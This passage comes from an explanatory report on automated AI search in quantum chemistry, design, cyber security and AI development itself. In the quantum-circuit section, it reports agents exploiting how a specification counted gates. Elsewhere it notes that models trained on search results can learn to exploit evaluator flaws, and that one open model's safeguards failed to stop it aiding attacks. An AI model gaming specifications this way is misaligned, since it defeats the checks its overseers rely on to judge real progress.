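| Fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold |
| Light-driven chemistry | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold |
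| Enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold |

On a fifth problem, searching a list with several queries at once, the new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries.

The arcsine result depended least on the new evaluator, although it looks the most impressive. The agents had already reached a cost of 415,200, about 1/260 of the baseline, with a restricted type of circuit that ordinary computers can simulate in seconds. Lean was essential only for the last 11 per cent reduction, which used gates that are hard to simulate. The baseline also dates from 2018, and Shirobokov and colleagues note that a more recent circuit for square roots could reduce its cost by up to a factor of three, which would bring the gain closer to 100-fold. However, the baseline circuit is less accurate than the agents' circuit.

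The three scientific simulations are better evidence for the method, because nobody could have tested those circuits by running them. The comparisons also look fairer. For the enzyme, the researchers first added later improvements from other papers to the baseline, which roughly halved the resources it required. The gain would have been about fivefold against the original published figure.

The main saving in the fusion problem came from moving the electrons onto a grid of positions, where no more than two can occupy the same point. This lets the new circuit ignore many impossible arrangements that the earlier method had to allow for. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates. Even so, a single run would take about 10¹¹ T gates on 4,338 qubits, far beyond any early quantum computer.

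The teams shared verified programs, useful lemmas and dead ends through a wiki. Because the verifier rechecked each program before it entered the wiki, a team could build on another's work without reviewing the code. Every four hours the teams also met in an online forum to criticise each other's unproven ideas. Once both channels were active, about 39 per cent of the improvement across the three simulations came from ideas that passed from one team to another.

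#### The expert labour

The agents found the circuits and wrote the proofs, but people did a great deal of work to make that possible. The paper's 25 authors include Nicholas Rubin and Guang Hao Low, who were first authors on the earlier papers behind the fusion and enzyme baselines. The researchers had to write the quantum logic from scratch, because Lean's existing tools for verifying programs rely on a mathematical structure that quantum conditions lack. They also chose the problems, worked out fair baselines, set up the agent teams and wrote the specifications.

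Writing a specification takes care because agents can exploit any gap in it. The enzyme task is to calculate the energies of a molecule. If the specification had covered only the lowest energy, a circuit with no gates could have passed by always returning the right number. The researchers therefore required the same circuit to work for every state within a range of energies. In another case, agents lowered their score by exploiting how the specification counted one type of gate, so the researchers had to revise it.

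A specification can also rule out good answers. To match the earlier method, the specification for light-driven chemistry requires the circuit to handle even states that cannot occur in nature. The enzyme specification fixes one mathematical description of the molecule, although better descriptions have produced much of the recent progress on this problem. Within those limits, the agents needed no hints about which ideas to try.

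### Cheap stand-ins for slow evaluators

Most laboratory sciences cannot replace experiments with proofs, but researchers can use a cheap proxy evaluator to choose candidates for expensive tests. Even a poor proxy can help a lot. Suppose a proxy's scores correlate with true quality at only 0.4, and both are normally distributed. If researchers test 20 candidates at random, the best will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. If the proxy scores a million candidates and researchers test its top 20, the best will be about 3.4 standard deviations above it. Reaching that level by testing at random would take about 2,000 tests.

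This calculation assumes that the correlation holds among the highest scorers, but search tends to break that correlation. Liu and colleagues trained a proxy on fluorescent protein sequences close to the natural one, then searched for sequences that the proxy predicted would be brighter. As the search moved further from the training data, the predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

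Their system, Janus, tries to prevent this by improving the proxy during the search. A language model writes small programs that use knowledge of the subject to predict a candidate's real score. For a battery, such a program might include equations for temperature and voltage. Janus adjusts the numbers in these programs to fit the real results so far. It favours proxies whose top few choices include the best candidates, even if their average error is larger, and relies less on a proxy whose recommendations turn out badly.

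Janus lets a candidate become a parent for later candidates only after the real evaluator, not just a proxy, has scored it. It also sends some candidates to the real evaluator without ranking them by proxy first, in case all the proxies make the same mistake.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search without proxies on five design tasks. They counted the real evaluations each search needed to reach 99 per cent of the simpler search's final improvement.

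| Task | Without proxies | With Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 |
| Separating colours of light on a chip | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59 per cent. Janus also finished with better designs on all five tasks. The evidence is limited because each comparison used only three runs and the "real" evaluator was itself a simulator. The battery task, for example, involved no physical cells.

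Cutting the number of evaluations by 59 per cent would be valuable in a laboratory, because it lets a search do about 2.4 times as much with the same budget. Laboratory searches would still be much slower than searches in mathematics, since a two-week experiment takes 1.2 million times as long as a one-second check.

### Research questions without a score

These methods can't yet handle open-ended research, because nobody can write a program that reliably scores the answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000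 for model calls, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

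Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak experiments. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for model calls, so a lack of money does not explain the result.

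The test is limited because it covered only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, but stronger models have appeared since.

The agents did have an evaluator of sorts, because they could send drafts to AI reviewers. These reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may already be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case an AI reviewer could guide a search. Their results cannot confirm this, because the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, as would a reviewer that rejects all papers regardless of quality. Testing whether AI reviewers can recognise good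 research would require giving them strong papers as well as weak ones.

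## What advantage does it give an actor with far more compute than others?

Even if automated search works only on problems with a reliable score, a company or state that can spend far more on those problems than its rivals might pull ahead of them. The argument that such a compute-rich actor gains a large and lasting advantage rests on four premises:

1. Results keep improving as spending rises.
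2. Few others can spend as much.
3. The actor can keep its results from others.
4. The results are worth a great deal to it.

All four conditions have to hold for the same result. For example, a record that nobody else had the compute to find gives little advantage if everyone can copy it the next day.

### Does the biggest spender get the best results?

On a single scored problem, an actor with far more compute has a smaller lead than the difference in compute suggests, because a hundred times as many independent tries may improve the best score by only one standard deviation. Extra compute matters more on hard problems where each answer either passes or fails. If each try has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a rival who can run 1,000 tries has a 1 per cent chance of finding an answer, while an actor who can run 100,000 has a 63 per cent chance.

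An actor with far more compute can also spread it across many problems. If it searches on a hundred problems while its rival searches on one, it should get about a hundred times as many results, as long as it doesn't run out of suitable problems. The first premise is therefore more convincing for searches across many problems than for a single record.

### Who can run a large search?

Matching many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results does not take the computing power of a large industrial lab. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which describes an open search system, claims that only a handful of such labs have enough to reproduce AlphaEvolve's results, but TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve's bound on the Erdős overlap problem with an open model and a run costing about $500. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems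 with free software developed in Brazil. With a small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), they beat AlphaEvolve on both of their problems about packing circles in a square, at about a tenth of the cost of using leading closed models. They did much worse than AlphaEvolve on the autocorrelation inequalities.

Small searches can cost even less. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports average costs of $0.48 to $3.06 for complete OpenEvolve runs on two small tasks. The code for *ShinkaEvolve* is also free to use and modify. However, unlike AlphaEvolve's developers, the followers could choose problems on which this kind of search had already worked.

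A large compute advantage matters more when each evaluation is expensive. Evaluating 5,000 candidates for 100 compute-hours each would cost $500,000 at an illustrative price of $1 an hour. Some evaluators also need rare machines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, used AlphaEvolve to write code for its Frontier supercomputer and tested the candidates on Frontier.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem gives a rough idea of what the largest searches cost. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours. At about $15 an hour, the rate for GPT-6 Astra's longer attempts on Erdős problems, the search would have cost around $13 million. The actual cost could be very different, since OpenAI used another model and some agents may have been idle. Many companies and most governments could spend that much on one problem, but a mathematics department could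 not.

#### Buying a search from Google

Since 9 July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve. The customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, Google's servers generate candidates, and the customer's own machines score them. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that Klarna tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. The retailer Coolblue cut its demand forecast error by over 5 per cent in only 200 iterations.

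AlphaEvolve customers don't get everything Google has. A Google tutorial lists two models they can use, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whereas Google's researchers used the newer Gemini 4 Carbon to search for quantum programs. Customers also pay for each candidate. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no prices and that all its performance figures came from Google or its customers.

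Customers also have to build the evaluator themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. One engineer quoted by InfoQ thinks the success of such systems depends mostly on how well people design the evaluator. For many companies, the obstacle may therefore be a shortage of people who can write a good one, which more computing power would not fix.

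#### How far behind are open models?

A rival that cannot use the best closed models can run its searches with open-weight ones. Gideoni and colleagues cite an estimate that capable open models cost 5 to 15 times less to use than leading closed models, so the same budget buys more tries.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on Epoch's index of general capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

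The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a similar comparison for cyber security. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber security at six to seven months in October 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing.

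Exclusive access to a model gives its owner a lead of months. A lead in computing power can last longer, because a rival who downloads an equally good model still needs machines to run it on. This advantage holds best for searches that use thousands of agents or evaluators that need a lot of computing power, and it doesn't hold for most of the small mathematical problems that made these systems famous.

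### Which results can the owner keep secret?

An actor can almost never benefit from a mathematical construction without revealing it, because the discoverer gets credit only by publishing. Anyone can then copy the construction, check it and try to improve it. For example, TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve's bound on the Erdős problem, and in October 2026 Song and colleagues used the same open model to lower the bound again, from 0.380876 to 0.380862.

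Even announcing a score without the construction can help rivals, just as AlphaEvolve found better Nikodym sets once its prompt said that they existed.

The owner of a private kernel, by contrast, can run it for years on its own machines while outsiders see, at most, faster or cheaper service. Google has published its data-centre scheduling rule but has only described the "counterintuitive" circuit in its next AI chip. Novikov and colleagues also mention a compiler improvement that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9 per cent. A rival who reads this learns that the saving is possible but still has to work out how to achieve it.

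Secrecy doesn't stop a rival from finding the same idea. The Berkeley researchers spent at most $20 on a search that found a faster, public version of the expert-balancing program that a leading AI company had kept private. The two versions use much the same method. Rivals can also find kernels for widely sold chips, because anyone can rent the chips and time new versions. On one task from a public kernel competition, a kernel from Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran in 2,198 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.

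A result is harder for rivals to match if they also lack the evaluator. An outsider would need records of the jobs that run in Google's data centres to search for a better scheduling rule there, and the design files of an unreleased Google chip to improve it. Without that data, even a rival with equal computing power and an equally good model could not test its candidates.

Companies that buy searches from Google can keep their evaluators and test data on their own machines, but Google's service stores the candidate programs and receives their scores. A company that wants to hide an algorithm from Google would have to run an open system instead.

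### Why is a 1 per cent saving worth more to a large owner?

A saving like the one from Google's scheduling rule is worth more to a company with a larger fleet of computers, but finding it costs about the same whatever the fleet's size. Suppose a search costs $50,000, including the engineers' time, and cuts computing costs by 1 per cent.

| | Large owner | Small owner |
|---|---|---|
| Annual computing cost | $10 billion | $1 million |
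| Annual saving | $100 million | $10,000 |
| Cost of the search | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Net result after one year | Gain of $99.95 million | Loss of $40,000 |

The search pays for itself within a year only if the owner spends more than $5 million a year on computing. The large owner would profit even from a saving of 0.001 per cent, which would be worth $100,000 a year.

One such saving gives the large owner only a small advantage, because it cuts the cost of each unit of work by just 1 per cent. Fifty successive savings of 1 per cent would cut that cost by about 40 per cent. The searches would cost the large owner $2.5 million in total, while the small owner could not justify even the first one. In practice, later savings would probably be harder to find, and few would apply to the whole fleet.

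Small owners can still benefit indirectly. If someone publishes a faster kernel in a shared library, every user gets the saving without paying for a search. A cloud company might also pass on part of its savings through lower prices, especially if it faces competition.

All four premises are most nearly true for private improvements to very large operations, such as Google's data centres and chips. Those searches need private data, the results can stay inside the company, and small percentage improvements are worth a lot of money. The advantage builds up gradually, so it is easy to overlook. A famous mathematical record is a much weaker example, because its value to the discoverer is mostly prestige.

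### Cyber security

Cybersecurity could give an actor with far more compute a more sudden advantage. Software can often check whether an attack on a test system has succeeded, so the problem suits automated search. The value of a working attack doesn't depend on how many computers the attacker owns, and the attacker has a strong reason to keep it secret.

AISI tests models on 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks where a model has to complete a multi-step attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models could complete only apprentice-level tasks in 2023, but in 2025 began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require over ten years of experience. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber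 evaluation*.

A completed simulation shows that a model can succeed, but not how often it succeeds or how its success rate depends on its budget. Testers can reset a test network after every failure, so repeated attempts raise the chance of success as in any other search, but on a real network a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then block the next one.

Open models are still weaker on the hardest tasks. AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than earlier open-weight models but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

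#### How defenders can use the same property

A software company can run the same kind of search on its own product before releasing it. The company has the source code and can test private copies as often as it likes without alerting anyone. After fixing a flaw, it can repeat the test to check the fix.

A simple model shows how much the defender's budget matters. Suppose that each attempt to find a certain flaw succeeds with probability p, for either side. The defender makes k attempts and fixes the flaw if it finds it. The attacker then makes m attempts. The chance that the defender misses the flaw and the attacker finds it is

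(1 − p)^k × (1 − (1 − p)^m).

This chance is low for very obvious flaws, which the defender will find, and for very obscure ones, which neither side will find. The table shows the highest this chance can be for any flaw when both sides make many attempts.

| Defender's attempts compared with the attacker's | Attacker's highest chance of success |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 72% |
| The same number | 25% |
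| Ten times as many | 3.5% |

A well-funded defender who searches first can therefore protect a product from attackers with smaller budgets. But the attacker needs only one flaw. If the product had 100 separate flaws of the most dangerous kind, an attacker facing a defender with ten times the budget would still have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one the defender had missed. The model also assumes every user installs the fix immediately, which rarely happens.

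Open models lag behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time. If defenders get access to the closed models first, they can look for flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability. The Decoder reports that AISI warns the lag is shrinking, leaving defenders less time to prepare. It adds that open models are much cheaper to run and have safeguards that are easy to bypass. A small open-source project may have neither the budget nor the staff to use this time, so it would depend on a larger organisation to search its code.

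### What happens to rules based on training compute?

Some laws use training compute to determine which AI models need closer oversight. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶, as did a US executive order that has since been rescinded.

The philosopher Toby Ord challenged this approach in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. If users can make a model more capable by spending more each time they use it, the training total no longer shows what the model can do. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which every tenfold increase in computing counts as one "order of magnitude":

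effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference compute.

With 10,000 times as much inference compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, would perform like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, well above both thresholds. This assumes that each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to adding 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, so four such increases add 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The factor of 0.7 is uncertain, with estimates from the underlying studies ranging from 0.5 to 1. At 0.5, the same model would only match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

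Counting inference compute towards the threshold would be a complicated fix. Ord points out that the current rules regulate dangerous models, whereas a combined threshold would depend on how someone uses a model. A developer can report how it trained a model but cannot know how much inference compute every later user will use. Inference is also easier than training to divide among many data centres, so monitoring the largest ones would reveal less.

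Many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference compute brings no improvement. An actor that uses a hundred times as much compute on each task can also run only a hundredth as many tasks on the same machines. The greatest concern is therefore an actor that uses a very large amount of compute on a few important tasks. Ord argues that the need for so much inference makes stealing a model less attractive to someone who wants to run it at scale, because the thief still has to pay for the inference, but theft could remain attractive to someone who needs only a few excellent answers.

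#### Ord's revision and other responses

Eight months later, Ord's revised essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), softened the first essay's claim that inference scaling threatened to "break" the approach based on training thresholds, saying instead that it "complicates" them. Ord adds that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with large amounts of compute, because they also benefit from extra inference. A threshold could therefore still identify the most important models, even if it misses some that become dangerous only with heavy use.

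*AI Governance at the Crossroads*, a Gradient Flow newsletter commentary, accepts the original argument and says current oversight does not address the gap. This claim overlooks the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, as Ord notes, requires developers to account for inference compute.

Ord also discussed unequal access in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and said that AI had stopped working that way when OpenAI introduced a tier costing ten times as much. The results on open systems make this less of a concern for problems that need only a few hundred dollars of search, but it remains a serious one for problems that need millions.

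One alternative is a second, lower training threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of extra inference. Another is to regulate models based on what they can do in tests. Ord says that the EU's AI Office can already designate models this way, but that SB 53 does not allow it.

Capability tests would need to use realistic budgets, especially for tasks with automated evaluators, which benefit most from extra inference. A regulator might spend $1,000 on a task on which a compute-rich actor would spend $10 million. By Ord's rule of thumb, that 10,000-fold difference would improve performance as much as a 600-fold increase in training compute, unless the model's performance plateaued first.

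## Can it speed up AI development itself?

AI companies can use automated search on their own work, because programs can score much of it. If search reduces the computing power needed for training, a company can use the freed computing power for more search, and the better models it trains can search more effectively. How far this loop goes depends on how much of AI development programs can score and on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

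### Which parts of AI development have an evaluator?

The table lists the main cases. "Loss" is a model's error when it predicts text it has not seen.

| Part of AI development | Evaluator | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Timing on a chip, with tests of the output | Rare wrong outputs |
| Training code | Time to finish a fixed training job | Faults that appear only on thousands of machines |
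| Training methods | Loss after a small run with a fixed budget | Whether the gain survives in a large run |
| Skills of a trained model | Benchmark scores | Skills that no benchmark tests |
| Whether a small-scale result holds at scale | A large training run | Little, but the run is slow and expensive |
| Choice of research direction | None | Not applicable |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. "Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for the loop in which AI helps improve AI, though some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for AI development that needs no humans.

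### What does each round have to return?

A single saving, such as AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time, does little to speed up AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a 1 per cent saving puts development about three days ahead of schedule but does not make later progress any faster.

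For the loop to speed up by itself, each gain has to lead to a larger one. Suppose that a gain of 1 per cent helps researchers find a further gain of r per cent in the next round, and so on. The total gain, in per cent, is roughly

1 + r + r² + r³ + …,

which adds up to 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. With r = 0.1, the original 1 per cent grows to 1.1 per cent and stops there. With r = 0.5, it grows to 2 per cent. If r is exactly 1, every round brings another 1 per cent, which is steady growth without acceleration. Only above 1 do the gains themselves grow. With r = 1.2, the tenth round alone brings 5.2 per cent.

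Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks a similar number into three parts:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the boost to research from one unit of extra capability, χ is the share of that boost that survives testing, review and retraining, and σ is how much harder the next unit is to find. If a is 20 per cent, half of that boost survives and the next unit is 15 per cent harder to find, R is 0.67 and the gains fade. In the simplest version of the model, more machines and staff speed up progress but leave R unchanged, so fast progress is not evidence that the loop sustains itself.

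R can also exceed 1 for a whole industry when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large at that laboratory and 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but if both gain 1 per cent, both gain 1.1 per cent in the next round.

Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why a loop that starts above the threshold may soon fall below it. First, some improvements have little room to continue. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Second, some improvements affect only part of the process. If two steps take equal amounts of computing and search makes one of them 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.98 times as fast. In either case, the growth spurt ends unless AI also begins to improve the remaining steps.

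### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, who works at METR, and eight fellow economists estimated the loop's strength by multiplying three numbers:

- **Return to research.** Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- **Effect of algorithms on capability.** They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where tripling the effective computing behind a model adds about 7 points. In the units of their formula this is 6.5.
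- **Effect of capability on research.** This is the increase in research productivity from one more point on the index, and nobody has measured it well.

For the product to exceed 1, the third number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

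The real figure was probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's researchers later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the return per point is rising.

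The result is sensitive to the inputs. The economists list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for reaching a conclusion. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* likewise warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or exclude in advance.

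### What have the companies measured?

The clearest result on a task with an automated evaluator comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and does not predict savings in real training. Production code that engineers have already tuned has much less room for improvement.

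Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index based on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading, or AL4, means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90 per cent of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large pieces of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages.

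The share of work done doesn't show how much faster research goes. If the 26 per cent represented working time and that time fell to zero, with everything else unchanged, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this kind of limit. Its engineers now produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest.

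Surveys are weaker evidence. The fourfold figure was the median answer of 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

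#### METR's estimate of a near-doubling

The best outside estimate came in November 2026, after METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3. It found that growth in computing did not explain the speedup and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people.

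METR listed several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much models have improved in general. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate analysis by the company.

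A loop below the threshold could still nearly double the speed. In the series above, r = 0.5 doubles the total gain, and then the effect levels off. A loop above the threshold would keep accelerating even if the company added no more people or machines, and one year's average is not enough to tell whether Anthropic's would.

### A safety problem with a score

If automated search speeds up only work that can be scored, it could improve models' capabilities faster than their safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data, mainly benchmarks, may not show whether this is happening. In one sample week in July, safety research used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing and about 12 per cent of the computing for AI-driven research. Computing is an imperfect measure of research effort, since safety research can take a lot of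 time without needing many machines.

Anthropic has shown that researchers can sometimes score progress on a safety problem. In a project it published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters if people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model got 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model 80 per cent, a method that reached 75 per cent would close three-quarters of the gap.

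Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and ran every experiment themselves and shared their findings as they went. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents had optimised a small-scale score, which turned out to be only a proxy for what the company needed. Many other safety questions, such as whether a model would behave differently if it knew nobody was watching, have no agreed upper limit to measure against, so it is unclear how much of the field could use the same approach.

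### Checked answers as training data

Search can also improve AI by producing training data. A company samples many attempts at problems that an evaluator can check, keeps those that pass and trains the model on them. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) treats this as a distinct kind of self-improvement and gives STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning, as an example. AlphaProof and OProver learned from their verified proofs in the same way.

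Training a model on the correct solutions it finds through search can lastingly improve its skill. Suppose a model solves each of 10,000 problems in one attempt out of 100. A hundred attempts at each would produce about 10,000 correct solutions, covering about 6,300 of the problems. If training on them raised the success rate to one in ten, later searches would need a tenth as many attempts. Wrong answers that pass the evaluator also enter the training data, so the model can learn to exploit the evaluator's flaws.

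The loop would be much more powerful if skill gained on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow, easily checked abilities than for broad ones, though they say some gains could spill over. They suggest, for example, that a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores might find a much more efficient way for models to learn.

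Anthropic's figures give some support to the idea of spillover. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time when the suggestion came from the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent when it came from Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time.

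None of this shows that training on checkable tasks caused the improvement, because companies change many things between one model and the next. A clean test would take two copies of the same model, train only one of them further on checkable tasks, and compare both on work that experts have to judge. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents handled the engineering well but dropped their most ambitious ideas too early, which suggests that any spillover to such work was still limited in mid-2026.

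### Could existing machines switch to search at once?

A compute overhang exists when installed computing power could move to a new use immediately, so that results jump without new hardware. The argument for one here is that the chips that serve customers and train models can also run searches. If a new model suddenly made many scored problems solvable, its owner could start searching without waiting for new data centres.

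A company that raises the share of its computing used on such problems from 1 per cent to 50 per cent immediately gets 50 times as much search. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase would take more than three years. Companies also already run large numbers of agents. In August, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is three times as many as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, although the two kinds of agent may use very different amounts of computing.

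OpenAI's records show how quickly a company can move computing power from one use to another. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by 59 per cent in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed.

Any switch, however, takes machines away from work they were already doing. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Those experiments are the evaluator for new training methods, so using their machines to generate more ideas would leave fewer to test the ideas on. A company can also make such a switch only once, because after it has moved half of its computing,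 moving the rest would only double the amount.

Small experiments are not a full substitute for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found algorithmic progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale, so some of the best improvements may barely show up in a small test. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing used for training. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves C at 10,000 until the company can also train with more computing.

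Successive rounds also take time. If confirming an improvement takes a 30-day training run, a company can complete only about 12 rounds a year. In Burtsev's model, as research capacity grows without limit, the growth rate of a self-sustaining loop approaches

ln R / τ,

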